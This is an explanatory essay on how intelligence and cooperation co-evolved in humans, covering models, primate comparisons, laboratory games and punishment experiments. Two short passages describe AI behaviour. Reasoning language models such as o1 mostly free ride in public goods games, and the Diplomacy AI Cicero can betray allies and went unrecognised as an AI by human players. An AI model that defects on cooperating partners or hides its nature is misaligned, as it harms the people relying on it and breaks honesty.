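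Mothers with helpers can have babies closer together, so each baby competes with its siblings for a mother who sometimes leaves it with someone else. Babies who could read an adult's mood and attract the adult's interest got more care and survived more often. Helpers also needed to like helping. On this account, understanding other minds began as a skill for winning care, which people later used for other purposes as adults.

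Human babies behave as if other people's attention were worth winning. At about six weeks they start smiling at people from a distance, which chimpanzee infants do not do with other chimpanzees. From about their first birthday they point at things just to share their interest, typically dozens of times a day, in every culture studied. They share attention much more readily with adults than with other babies.

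Evidence from marmosets, small South American monkeys that also breed cooperatively, gives Hrdy mixed support. In *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)*, Sehner, Willems and colleagues (2022) gave 25 captive animals four puzzles containing food, sometimes alone and sometimes in their family groups. The odds that a marmoset would solve a puzzle were more than seven times higher in a group. The hardest puzzle required removing a stick, pulling a slider and then drawing up a string. Eight marmosets in groups solved it a total of 51 times, while only two solved it alone, once each. The animals in groups succeeded mainly because they kept trying, especially after seeing a companion succeed. Sehner and colleagues think that this depends on tolerance and that cooperative breeding pushed human ancestors in the same direction. But they tested no species in which mothers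 rear their young alone, so the experiment cannot show that shared care is the reason marmosets did better in groups.

Marmosets are also a problem for Hrdy because cooperative breeders like them have unusually small brains among non-human primates, according to *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*. Helpers may free a mother to invest more in each baby, but this doesn't explain why the extra investment should go into the baby's brain. And charming an adult is much simpler than following a law or running a market.

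Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera therefore combine the two theories. Mothers who had help with child care could forage more, and the helpers shared what they brought back. Skills that first helped babies get care were also useful to adult foragers, and children who practised adult skills early became better foragers. The combined theory deals with the weakness of each, but it is harder to refute because almost any age at which a skill appears would fit it.

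### Restraining bullies

Even skilled partners will not share food for long if the strongest one can take it all. The American anthropologist Christopher Boehm observed that hunter-gatherers generally refuse to let anyone dominate them. They mock a boastful hunter and ignore his orders, and if he persists they may expel or even kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weaker members together dominate the strongest.

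In the primatologist Richard Wrangham's theory of human temperament, intelligence made people more cooperative by making it dangerous to be a bully. He distinguishes reactive aggression, which is hot-tempered and immediate, from proactive aggression, which is planned. Language let the weaker men in a band share their complaints, confirm that they agreed and plan to kill a tyrant by surprise, at little risk to each of them. Over many generations, hot-tempered men died this way more often than others, and people became tamer, much as domestic animals did under human breeders.

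Wrangham points to fossils showing that human faces became smaller and less heavily built over roughly the last 300,000 years, as animals' faces often do under domestication. But some biologists doubt that domesticated animals share a common set of changes, and the fossils don't show why ancient men died.

The behaviour of bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees, suggests that restraint may not need language. Unrelated female bonobos forage together, share food and defend it together against males, according to *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues, 2023). Bonobos have even adopted infants from other communities, whereas chimpanzees often kill outsiders. Bonobos cannot plot an execution, so language might still explain why restraint went further in humans. Townsend and colleagues place the beginnings of human tolerance much earlier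 than Wrangham does, after the human and chimpanzee lines separated 6 to 9 million years ago. They suggest that ancestors who spent more time on the ground needed each other for protection against predators.

Wrangham's theory also requires much cooperation at the start. The men who kill a tyrant must trust one another with a dangerous secret, and those who take no part benefit just as much. The theory does not imply equality for everyone either, because a coalition that can remove a bully can also enforce its wishes on women, young men and anyone who does not conform.

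### Norms that spread between groups

People in different places restrain bullies in different ways, and they learn how from the people around them. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, regard this ability to learn customs as the main source of large-scale cooperation. In their account, people copy the majority and punish those who break local norms, so neighbouring groups become and remain different. Groups whose norms help them work together then last longer, grow faster, attract more migrants or are copied by other groups. This process is called cultural group selection, and it can happen through war or without it.

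Genes then adapt to the culture. In a society that enforces norms, people who learn them quickly and feel ashamed to break them avoid punishment and keep friends and partners, so genes that favour these traits spread. Humans thus evolve an inborn readiness to learn and enforce rules, although the rules vary.

Cultural differences between groups are also much larger than genetic ones. In 2009 Richerson, Adrian Bell and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries and found that about 8 percent of the variation in people's answers to a survey of values lay between the countries, against about half a percent of genetic variation. Selection between groups therefore has far more variation to act on in culture than in genes. People also enforce norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, for example by punishing someone who has cheated a stranger. Researchers call this third-party punishment,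 and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites it as a possible explanation for cooperation in large groups and in brief encounters with strangers.

People copy successful individuals as well as the majority, and in a public goods game the most successful players are the free riders. *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2017) found that players contributed less when they could see how successful players behaved. Defenders of cultural group selection can fairly reply that anonymous players in a laboratory have no norms to enforce and no rival groups to outdo, but this means that copying by itself does not favour cooperation. Nor do conformity and punishment, which can preserve a harmful custom just as well as a useful one. Cultural group selection can therefore explain cooperation only if competition between groups is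 strong and frequent enough to weed out harmful customs.

### A model in which cooperation comes first

These accounts are mostly verbal, so it is hard to tell whether their steps would follow from one another. Dos Santos and West worked out one sequence mathematically. In their model, individuals live in groups of $n$ and inherit a probability $x$ of contributing to a public good, at a cost $c$, and a probability $y$ of developing better cognition, at a cost $d$. Each contribution produces a benefit $b$, which the whole group shares equally.

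Better cognition makes a contribution more valuable by an amount $b_C$, for example because a clever hunter can predict where the prey will run. Clever individuals may also achieve more together than separately, by coordinating or communicating, and a number $\alpha$ measures this synergy. If $r$ is an individual's relatedness to the others in its group, natural selection favours contributing when

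$$\frac{(1-y)\,b + y\,(b+b_C)\,e^{\alpha y}}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\,r\bigr] > c.$$

The fraction is each member's share of a contribution. The bracket counts the contributor's own share in full and weights the other $n-1$ shares by relatedness.

Suppose that groups have four members and that contributing costs 1 and produces 2.4, shared equally, with no synergy. Each member gets 0.6 from a contribution. Among strangers the contributor loses, as in Fehr and Gächter's game, where the contributor got back 0.4. If the other three members are half-siblings, with $r = 1/4$, the shares are worth $0.6 \times 1.75 = 1.05$ to the contributor's genes, slightly more than the cost. Cooperation therefore evolves first through kinship.

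Now suppose that better cognition reduces an individual's fitness by 0.2 and adds 2 to its contribution, or 0.5 for each group member. Among half-siblings, each improved contribution raises the contributor's inclusive fitness by 0.875, so selection favors better cognition once about 23 percent of individuals contribute. Below that level, there is too little cooperation for intelligence to improve. Synergy between clever individuals cannot start the process either, because the first one has no clever partners. Once both traits are present, each makes the other more beneficial, until everybody is clever and contributes.

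A contribution now produces 4.4, of which the contributor gets back 1.1. This is more than they put in, so they gain by contributing even if the other members are strangers. The table shows how cooperation changes with relatedness.

| Group | Are members clever? | Relatedness to others | Value of contributing 1 | Does cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 members | No | 0 | 0.6 | No |
| 4 members | No | 1/4 | 1.05 | Yes |
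| 4 members | Yes | 1/4 | 1.93 | Yes |
| 4 members | Yes | 0 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 5 members | Yes | 0 | 0.88 | No |
| 5 members, synergy of 0.2 | Yes | 0 | 1.07 | Yes |

Dos Santos and West tested the sequence with simulations in which relatedness fell to 1/100 halfway through. Populations that had evolved both cooperation and cognition went on cooperating if cognition raised the returns enough, but defectors took over those that had evolved only cooperation. Group size still limits cooperation. In the example, the synergy that sustains cooperation in a group of five would be too weak in a group of six, where the contributor would get back only about 0.9.

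In the model, intelligence makes cooperation so productive that individuals do better by cooperating than by cheating, as when starlings gain from a larger group. It does not make them kinder or better at detecting cheats. This mechanism can explain cooperation in a hunt where each extra skilled hunter greatly improves the chance of a kill, but it probably doesn't explain why people pay taxes in a country of millions.

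### When the clever exploit the rest

Intelligence might also help individuals take more than their share, and dos Santos and West allowed for this in a version of the model they called Machiavellian. In this version, an individual's share depends on its cognition relative to the group's average, and a number $g$ sets how much a clever individual can take. With $g = 1$, one clever individual among three ordinary ones takes 1.6 times an equal share and leaves the others 0.8 each. If all four contribute in the example above, the clever individual gets 3.84 and the others get 1.92 each, although its cleverness has produced nothing.

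This kind of intelligence spreads more easily than the useful kind. Even among strangers, it is an advantage once about 11 percent of individuals contribute. When everyone is clever, each again gets an equal 2.4, and the 0.2 that each used for cognition brings no benefit. But anyone who gave it up would do worse, because one ordinary individual among three clever ones would get only about 1.4. This resembles Humphrey's ratchet, except that it can begin only when there are cooperators to exploit.

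Whether cooperation survives a fall in relatedness depends only on how much intelligence adds to the common good. If it adds nothing, a contributor among strangers still gets back 0.6, and cooperation collapses however intelligent everyone is. If it adds 2, as before, cooperation lasts even though more intelligent individuals also exploit less intelligent ones. Here, relatedness helps productive intelligence spread but hinders purely exploitative intelligence, because its victims are relatives.

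### Did intelligence or cooperation come first?

In Humphrey's theory, intelligence came first, or at least could grow without any increase in cooperation. Similarly, in Wrangham's theory, people needed language before they could become much tamer. Hrdy thinks shared care came first, and Tomasello thinks people needed partners before they developed the skills for working with them. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich think people had to be able to learn from others before norms could accumulate, but that the norms then reshaped the mind.

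A computer simulation suggests that social intelligence could come before cooperation. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) designed artificial agents that infer what others want and believe and cooperate with those they judge to be like themselves. Cooperation evolved among these agents in the simulation. Real animals, however, can fake good intentions, and where this pays, better mind-reading would also favour better deception. *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading* (2010) argues that cooperation between non-relatives is stable if individuals can reliably detect a cooperative partner, but that this is very hard where deception pays.

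Models in which cooperation comes first differ on how it affects the brain. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, working with a partner reduces brain size, because each can rely on the other's skills instead of spending energy on its own. This would fit the naked mole-rat, which is the most specialised cooperative breeder among mole-rats and has the smallest brain for its size. In dos Santos and West's model, cooperation makes intelligence more valuable. The disagreement is over whether a clever partner replaces one's own skill or makes it more useful, and each could be true of different tasks. One person can keep watch for a whole camp, but a hunter's ability to read signals is of little use if nobody else has it. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* that group life creates uncertainty about companions but can also remove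 other uncertainties that an animal would otherwise need intelligence to resolve.

Cooperation might instead have begun through conflict between groups. In Gavrilets's model (*Collective action and the collaborative brain*, 2015), the ability to collaborate is more likely to evolve first through such conflict, after which people use it to deal with nature. Dos Santos and West object that this cooperation might fade if conflict between groups became rare, because intelligence in the model does not change whether individuals benefit from free riding.

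Comparisons between living species show that tolerance and social intelligence can vary separately, which counts against any theory in which one automatically brings the other. Some macaque species are tolerant and others despotic, yet *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* reports no matching difference in how well they understand others' minds. Marmosets are tolerant and share child care without having large brains, while chimpanzees reason well but divide food much less fairly than children do. Among wolves, Dale, Marshall-Pescini and Range (2020), in *What matters for cooperation?*, found that the relationship between two partners affected their performance on three cooperative tasks more than learning speed or self-control did. But they measured general abilities, not social intelligence, and compared wolves only with other wolves.

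More decisive tests are possible. Dos Santos and West propose counting successful hunts in modern hunter-gatherer societies. If skilled hunters make each other more effective, ten of them should succeed more than twice as often as five, though researchers would have to check that the smaller parties didn't contain more shirkers. Within a primate species, less closely related partners should cooperate on the tasks that take the most thought, even if they can't punish or avoid cheats. If rivalry drives intelligence, cleverness should instead increase with the amount of conflict within groups.

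Fossils cannot preserve intentions, so the order in which intelligence and cooperation evolved in humans is harder to test. Townsend and colleagues think tolerance and simple cooperation were already growing in the first few million years after the human lineage split from chimpanzees, when brain size changed little. That order would fit theories that put cooperation first, but the paper's evidence for early tolerance comes mostly from the behavior of living bonobos and chimpanzees. Ancient DNA could eventually provide better evidence by showing how closely related the members of ancient bands were. If unrelated people were already hunting together before human brains grew, kinship cannot have started the process as dos Santos and West suppose, although they allow that a shared danger, such as predators, could have started it instead.

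## Do more intelligent individuals cooperate more?

Researchers can measure people's intelligence and then watch them play cooperation games. The main experiments measure abstract reasoning rather than social intelligence, and someone can be good at puzzles but bad at noticing that a colleague is upset. Still, if intelligence in general made people more cooperative, we should see it in these games.

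### Groups sorted by test score

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) invited students, mostly at the University of Warwick, to a laboratory on two days. On the first day, the students took a Raven test, which involves picking the missing piece of a visual pattern. On the second, those who scored above the median played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another, while the rest played it in a separate session. Almost none of the students guessed how the researchers had divided them.

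In each round, two players who cooperated earned 48 points each, and two who defected earned 25 each. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other 12. After each round, a computer continued the match with probability 0.75, so a match lasted four rounds on average. When a match ended, everyone got a new anonymous partner.

The 66 higher scorers and the 64 lower scorers cooperated about equally often at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 percent among the higher scorers but stayed at about 40 percent among the lower scorers.

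The higher scorers do not seem to have been nicer. Their first choices were no more cooperative, and they were no more likely to say afterwards that they cooperated because it was right or because it felt good. They were better at sticking to a plan. Lower scorers more often defected just after a round in which both players had cooperated. This gained them 2 points but usually made the partner defect too. Such lapses made up only about 2.5 percent of choices after mutual cooperation, but their effects built up over a session. Proto and colleagues compare them to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but still fail to apply it.

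If this explanation is right, test scores should not matter in a game without temptation. In a stag hunt, two players who cooperate earn 48 each and anyone who backs out gets only 25, so neither gains by backing out. Among 102 students who played it, higher and lower scorers both cooperated early and kept cooperating. In a different game, played by 104 students, a player could gain 4 points by abandoning a compromise, and the higher scorers again did better.

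The effects of personality did not last as long. Among 114 students sorted by agreeableness, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the gap shrank with experience. Among 122 students sorted by conscientiousness, the more conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because cautious people did not want to risk a partner's defection.

Researchers cannot assign intelligence at random, so something else associated with high intelligence scores could explain the difference in cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma players with higher and lower intelligence scores had similar personalities and cultural backgrounds, which rules out the most obvious alternatives.

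### Why the chance of meeting again matters

Proto and colleagues also ran the prisoner's dilemma with 110 students and a continuation probability of 0.5, so a match lasted only two rounds on average. Cooperation was now low in both groups, except in one higher-scoring session, where it rose.

Cooperation should be able to survive even in such short matches. A player who defects on a cooperative partner gains 2 points once, but loses 23 in every later round if the partner stops cooperating. If both players retaliate this way, they do best to cooperate whenever the chance of another round is at least 8 percent. But players don't know in advance whether a new partner is willing to cooperate. The table shows the average points per match for a player who always defects and for one who reciprocates, meaning they cooperate first and answer defection with defection.

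| Player's strategy | Partner's strategy | Points in a match of four rounds on average | Points in a match of two rounds on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocates | Reciprocates | 192 | 96 |
| Always defects | Reciprocates | 125 | 75 |
| Reciprocates | Always defects | 87 | 37 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 100 | 50 |

In the longer matches, a player who reciprocates instead of defecting gains 67 points with a reciprocating partner and loses 13 with a defecting one. Reciprocating earns more on average than defecting if more than about 16 percent of the other players reciprocate. In the shorter matches the gain is only 21 points and the loss is still 13, so the threshold rises to about 38 percent.

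By the end of the sessions with short matches, about 40 percent of the higher scorers and 23 percent of the lower scorers were reciprocating, and everybody else always defected. Defecting was therefore the better choice for the lower scorers, while the higher scorers would have earned about the same either way. In the longer matches, 53 percent of the lower scorers reciprocated, so reciprocating was clearly the better choice. Even so, 44 percent of them always defected, compared with only 4 percent of the higher scorers. By this estimate, the lower scorers who always defected earned about a fifth less per round than they could have.

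In these experiments, intelligence helped people find the strategy that paid and stick to it. Cooperation paid when the players were likely to meet again and enough of the others were willing to cooperate.

### When clever and less clever people meet

Outside the laboratory, people of different abilities mostly interact with one another. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared groups separated by intelligence score with mixed groups, using 214 participants at the University of Heidelberg, the same payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.75. In about the first 20 matches, groups of lower scorers cooperated 22 percentage points less than mixed groups and earned 5.6 points less per round. Groups of higher scorers cooperated 10 percentage points more than mixed groups and earned 2.5 points more per round. In later matches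 the higher scorers' advantage disappeared, but the lower scorers' disadvantage remained.

Mixing higher and lower scorers raised cooperation and earnings on average, but the lower scorers gained while the higher scorers lost a little. The lower scorers seem to have learned to cooperate from the higher scorers, who were less likely to resume cooperating after a partner defected than when they played among themselves. Proto and colleagues explain this harsher response with a model in which less able players make more mistakes carrying out their strategies. Forgiving strategies do worse when partners often defect by mistake, so harsher strategies become more common.

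The players in that experiment didn't know each other's scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues report in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that revealing scores reduces cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, higher scorers trusted partners less if they knew those partners had scored lower. In a game where two players must agree on one of two outcomes and each prefers a different one, higher scorers used what they knew about their partner to try to force their own preference, provided the two outcomes weren't too unequal. This disrupted coordination.

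### Does reflection make people selfish?

In a single-round trust game that Stephen Burks and others ran, people with higher test scores handed more money to a stranger who was free to keep it. When a stranger trusted them with money, they returned more than others did if the sum was large and less if it was small. Someone interested only in their own payoff would free ride in a game played once, but the more intelligent players may have been following habits that serve them well in ordinary life, where they meet people again.

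Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) proposed in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* that such habits are the source of much human cooperation. They reported ten studies in which people who decided faster tended to be more cooperative. In their theory, people learn in daily life that cooperation benefits them, so they cooperate by intuition until they reflect and realize that the stranger they are dealing with can't return the favor.

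In one of these studies, groups of four students played a single public goods game. Each student had 4 dollars, and the experimenters doubled whatever the players contributed and divided it equally among the four, so a contributor got back half of each contribution. Some students had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. Students who had to decide quickly contributed about 15 percentage points more of their money when the analysis excluded everyone who missed the time limit or answered too early, but only 8.6 points more when it included them.

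Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated this study in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants. All the laboratories committed to the method in advance, and Rand advised on it. The people under time pressure contributed 0.37 points less than the others, practically no difference. When the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions, the students under time pressure appeared to contribute 10.4 points more.

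Leaving out people who decided too slowly or too quickly is misleading because it removes different kinds of people from the two groups. In the replication, 66 percent of those under time pressure were too slow, while only 7.5 percent of the others were too quick. Suppose that half of all people decide quickly and give 60 percent of their money, the other half decide slowly and give 40 percent, and a time limit changes nobody's choice. Dropping the slow people from the time-pressure group leaves an average of 60 percent, against 50 percent in the other group, so the time limit falsely seems to raise giving by 10 percentage points.

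Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that a time limit has no effect on people who ignore it, so including them hides part of any real effect. But if the effect had been 10 points among the third of participants who met the limit, the overall difference would still have been about 3 points. *Is intuition really cooperative?* describes an experiment designed to deal with this problem, which did find more cooperation under time pressure, and calls the result the first such evidence from researchers with no connection to the original group.

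The other evidence is inconsistent. Rand's own 2016 meta-analysis of 51 studies and 15,850 people found that intuition increased cooperation in games where defecting always pays more. Of the 27 studies in it that manipulated how much time people had, 12 were by unaffiliated researchers, and none of those 12 found that time pressure increased cooperation. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, made eight comparisons in three online experiments. People under time pressure gave more in four of them, less in three and the same in one. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* also found no significant effect of time pressure, even after excluding people who misunderstood the game.

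So hurrying people probably changes their cooperation little, if at all. Quick decisions may be linked to generous ones simply because cooperating takes little thought once it is normal in a group. In the Warwick experiments, higher scorers came to cooperate quickly and took longer when they were about to defect.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests whether longer reasoning makes language models more or less cooperative. Eight models from four companies each made a single public goods decision 100 times. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o, which answers directly, cooperated 96 times, and o1, which reasons at length first, cooperated 20 times. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 100 to 2 with reasoning, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet only went from 99 to 93, so long reasoning does not always lead to free riding. In ten-round games, o1 earned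 more than GPT-4o when they were in the same group, yet groups made up only of o1 averaged 740 points, against 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o. When grouped with GPT-4o, o1 cooperated more as the rounds went on, but in all-o1 groups cooperation stayed at about 20 percent. The higher scorers at Warwick, by contrast, learned to cooperate with one another, though o1 was told only that future interactions were uncertain. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much more capable ones have since appeared. Language models also learn from human writing, including writing about these games, so their choices are weak evidence of how reasoning affects people.

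### Reading other minds, for better or worse

A test of visual patterns doesn't measure how well someone understands other people, and that ability could either increase or reduce cooperation. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) point out in *Theory of Mind* that what others do depends on what they believe about you, both when they stand to gain by competing with you and when they stand to gain by cooperating. Byrne and Corp found that members of primate species with a larger neocortex deceived one another more often, which is evidence that primates use this ability to compete.

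The AI system Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances that they may later break. It predicts the other players' moves from their messages and the position on the board, then plans its own moves and messages. It would need the same predictions to keep an ally as to betray one. Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025) note in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* that Cicero beat expert human players who did not realise it was an AI.

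Thinking further ahead about another person can even leave both worse off. In the centipede game, two players take turns, and each can either take the larger share of a pot of money or pass so that the pot grows. As in the ten-round public goods game, reasoning backwards from the end implies that the first player should take the money at once. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that people who are better at this kind of reasoning end the game earlier, when the pot is smaller. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) simulated evolution in this game. Individuals who reasoned only a limited number of steps ahead did well under certain conditions, one of which was that they sometimes made mistakes.

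Theory of mind can support cooperation if people use it to decide whom to help. In the simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, each "Bayesian Reciprocator" tries to maximise

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} B_{ij}\,R_j,$$

where $R_i$ is its own payoff, $R_j$ is another player's payoff, and $B_{ij}$ is how strongly it believes, from 0 to 1, that the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. It cares about others in proportion to that belief. Suppose Bob can give Alice 3 points at a cost of 1. He starts with a belief of 1/2, so giving is worth $-1 + 3 \times 1/2 = 0.5$ to him, and he gives. He would stop if his belief fell below 1/3, which is the ratio of cost to benefit in Nowak's rules for reciprocity.

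Bob changes his belief by asking how likely each type of player would be to do what Alice did. Suppose he also thinks there is a 1/4 chance that she is selfish and a 1/4 chance that she helps everybody, and that players accidentally do the wrong thing about one time in 40. If Alice refuses to help at the first opportunity, the most likely explanation by far is that she is selfish, and Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator falls from 50 percent to about 5 percent. But if she refuses after Bob has refused to help her, a reciprocator would have done the same, and his belief rises to about 66 percent, whereas tit-for-tat would treat both refusals in the same way.

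To make this distinction, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. The simulated players avoid this by working out what a neutral observer would conclude from the events they have both seen.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put reciprocators, selfish players and unconditional helpers in populations of ten and let the more successful types spread. Reciprocators won if each pair met at least three times, and selfish players won otherwise. With nine meetings, reciprocators won even when players made mistakes almost 30 percent of the time. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, fixed cooperative rules such as tit-for-tat fail once players make mistakes more than 10 percent of the time.

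Reciprocators also won when players never met twice but could all watch each other's choices. They stopped winning when players misperceived about 7.5 percent of those choices. Misperceptions do more harm than mistaken actions because they leave two observers with different opinions of the same player, while each assumes the other saw the same thing. Nowak's rule for reputation does not account for these conflicting opinions, and theory of mind only partly resolves them.

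The selfish players in the simulations choose whatever gives them the highest payoff in the current round, so none of them cooperates to earn trust and then exploits it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can imitate a reciprocator's behaviour without in effect becoming one, but this holds only as long as the imitator has to keep pretending. An imitator who knew that a match was about to end could stop cooperating in the last round.

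## What does cooperation cost, and where does it break down?

Cooperation often fades even when no one sets out to betray the others. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* (2024) reanalyses an experiment in which about 250 people played 27 public goods games in a row. The average contribution fell from 6.53 tokens in the first game to 1.64 in the ninth and 1.07 in the last. From the third game on, at least half of the players gave nothing, though about a fifth still gave something at the end.

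### Why contributions fall

Most people who play these games give if they expect others to give, and economists call them conditional cooperators. Researchers identify them by asking each player how much they would put in if the other three put in an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, 2 tokens and so on. *The determinants of trust* (2024), which used this method with representative samples in six OECD countries, measures conditional cooperation by the slope of a player's answers. A slope of 1 means that the player matches the others token for token, and a slope of 0 means that the others' behaviour makes no difference.

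Contributions can fall towards zero even in a group of conditional cooperators. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to the many people who want to give a little less than the others. If four players each give 10 tokens in the first round, and then 80 percent of what the others gave on average in the previous round, they each give 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third and 1.3 in the tenth, although any of them would have given more if the others had.

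One free rider can do similar damage in a group of perfect matchers. If three players copy the others' average exactly and the fourth gives nothing, each matcher sees an average a third lower than their own contribution. Matchers who start by giving 10 tokens give less than 2 by the fifth round. They can punish the free rider only by giving less, which also hurts the other matchers.

Laboratory games last an hour or two, so they can't show how cooperation changes over years. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) followed 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. They borrowed in groups of about five that included no close relatives, and if a group failed to repay in full, all its members lost access to further credit. A member could therefore pay less than a fair share and hope that the others would cover the rest.

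Repayment started high and then slipped. Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of each monthly payment made on time fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month, then jumped by 4.24 points when the next loan began. Before each loan, the lender's staff reminded the members of their joint responsibility. The jumps grew larger with each new loan, but the decline that followed was also faster, even though the lender kept dropping the groups that repaid worst.

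Sabin and colleagues argue that borrowers were not simply learning that free riding was profitable, since they would be unlikely to forget that each time a new loan arrived. Many groups also repaid most of a loan and then lost their credit anyway, which benefited nobody. In interviews, borrowers described becoming "relaxed" and "tired of paying". The study can't fully separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of fresh money, and the lender recorded only group payments, so we don't know which members fell short. Still, the results suggest that cooperation needs upkeep even where everyone has strong reasons to maintain it.

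### Paying to punish

Punishment lets cooperators respond to free riders without harming everyone else. In half the rounds of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players could see what each member of their group had given and then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each penalty point cut the target's earnings for the round by a tenth. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4, and ten cost 30.

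Players contributed more when they could punish each other. In groups that changed every round, the average contribution was 11.5 tokens with punishment and 3.7 without. In groups that stayed together, it was 17.0 with punishment and 7.5 without. By the tenth round, 82.5 percent of players in the fixed groups with punishment gave everything they had. Rational players who cared only about money would never punish, so the option should have made no difference. Players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others received 6.8 penalty points on average, which took away about two-thirds of their earnings. When players in fixed groups were punished for holding tokens back, they gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time.

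Players punished even in the last round, and even in sessions where they knew they would never meet the same person twice. Fehr and Gächter think the reason is anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting someone who had given 2 tokens while the rest gave 14 to 18, and the students' median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who imagined being the free rider expected even more anger from the others, with a median of 7. In 2002 Fehr and Gächter called this behaviour altruistic punishment and argued that it helps explain why people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again.

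In the first round, punishment left groups earning about 40 percent less than groups that could not punish. Punishing groups whose members stayed the same came out ahead from the fourth round and were earning about 20 percent more by the tenth. Those whose members changed every round needed nine rounds to get ahead.

### Who punishes those who don't punish?

If punishment makes free riders contribute, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did not punish. Punishing is therefore a public good too, and people can free ride on it. This is called the second-order free-rider problem.

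Suppose one player in a fixed group spends 4 tokens to give a free rider three penalty points, and the free rider responds by contributing 4.6 more tokens, the average response in those groups. Each of the other three players then earns an extra 1.84 tokens. After one round, the punisher is 2.16 tokens worse off, while the two players who did not punish are each 1.84 better off. If the free rider keeps up the higher contribution, the punisher has a net gain after three rounds but is still 4 tokens behind each of those two players.

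Punishing the bystanders doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then punish those who fail to punish the bystanders. A government has the same problem. Ribbonfarm's *Minimum Viable Superorganism* imagines 100 selfish neighbours who want a fence to keep out wild animals, and points out that officials who made them build it would already have to be cooperating with each other.

The essay's solution is prestige. People buy drinks for a hero because they want a useful ally, so rewarding the hero isn't a sacrifice. This works best for conspicuous deeds, and it is harder to see why anyone would court a person who quietly pays their taxes. Another solution is to make punishment a joint effort. In Baum and Richerson's *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025), groups of ten students played ten rounds of a game in which the effectiveness of punishment depended on how many players joined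 in. Each group passed written advice to the next, or some members stayed on to play with the next group. Over these "generations" the groups learned to coordinate their punishment.

### Punishing the generous

People can also turn their anger on those who give most. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran nearly the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. In every city, some students punished people who had given at least as much as they had themselves, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. In some cities, students punished these contributors about as harshly as free riders.

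| Students in | Average contribution without punishment (of 20) | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, the students in Muscat and Dnipropetrovsk gave more than those in Boston. The large differences appeared when students could punish one another. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

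Revenge explains part of this. Students who had lost tokens in one round tended to spend more on punishing cooperators in the next, presumably because they suspected that cooperators had punished them. They could not see who had punished them, so they must often have punished the wrong person. Some may also have disliked being shown up by someone more generous. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (2026) found that punishing to come out ahead was less common than punishing to avoid being worse off than someone else, although punishing to come out ahead also cost more.

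Antisocial punishment was harsher where the rule of law was weaker and where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* notes that China doesn't fit, because the students in Chengdu did little of it. These national traits tend to go together, and 16 groups of students are too few to tell which traits matter.

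It is also uncertain whether antisocial punishment lowers cooperation or low cooperation causes antisocial punishment. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) varied the proportion of cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma and found more antisocial punishment when cooperation was common. This makes the second explanation unlikely and the first more likely. Yet in the cities where students punished cooperators most, contributions were already low in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Perhaps those students arrived expecting little from strangers.

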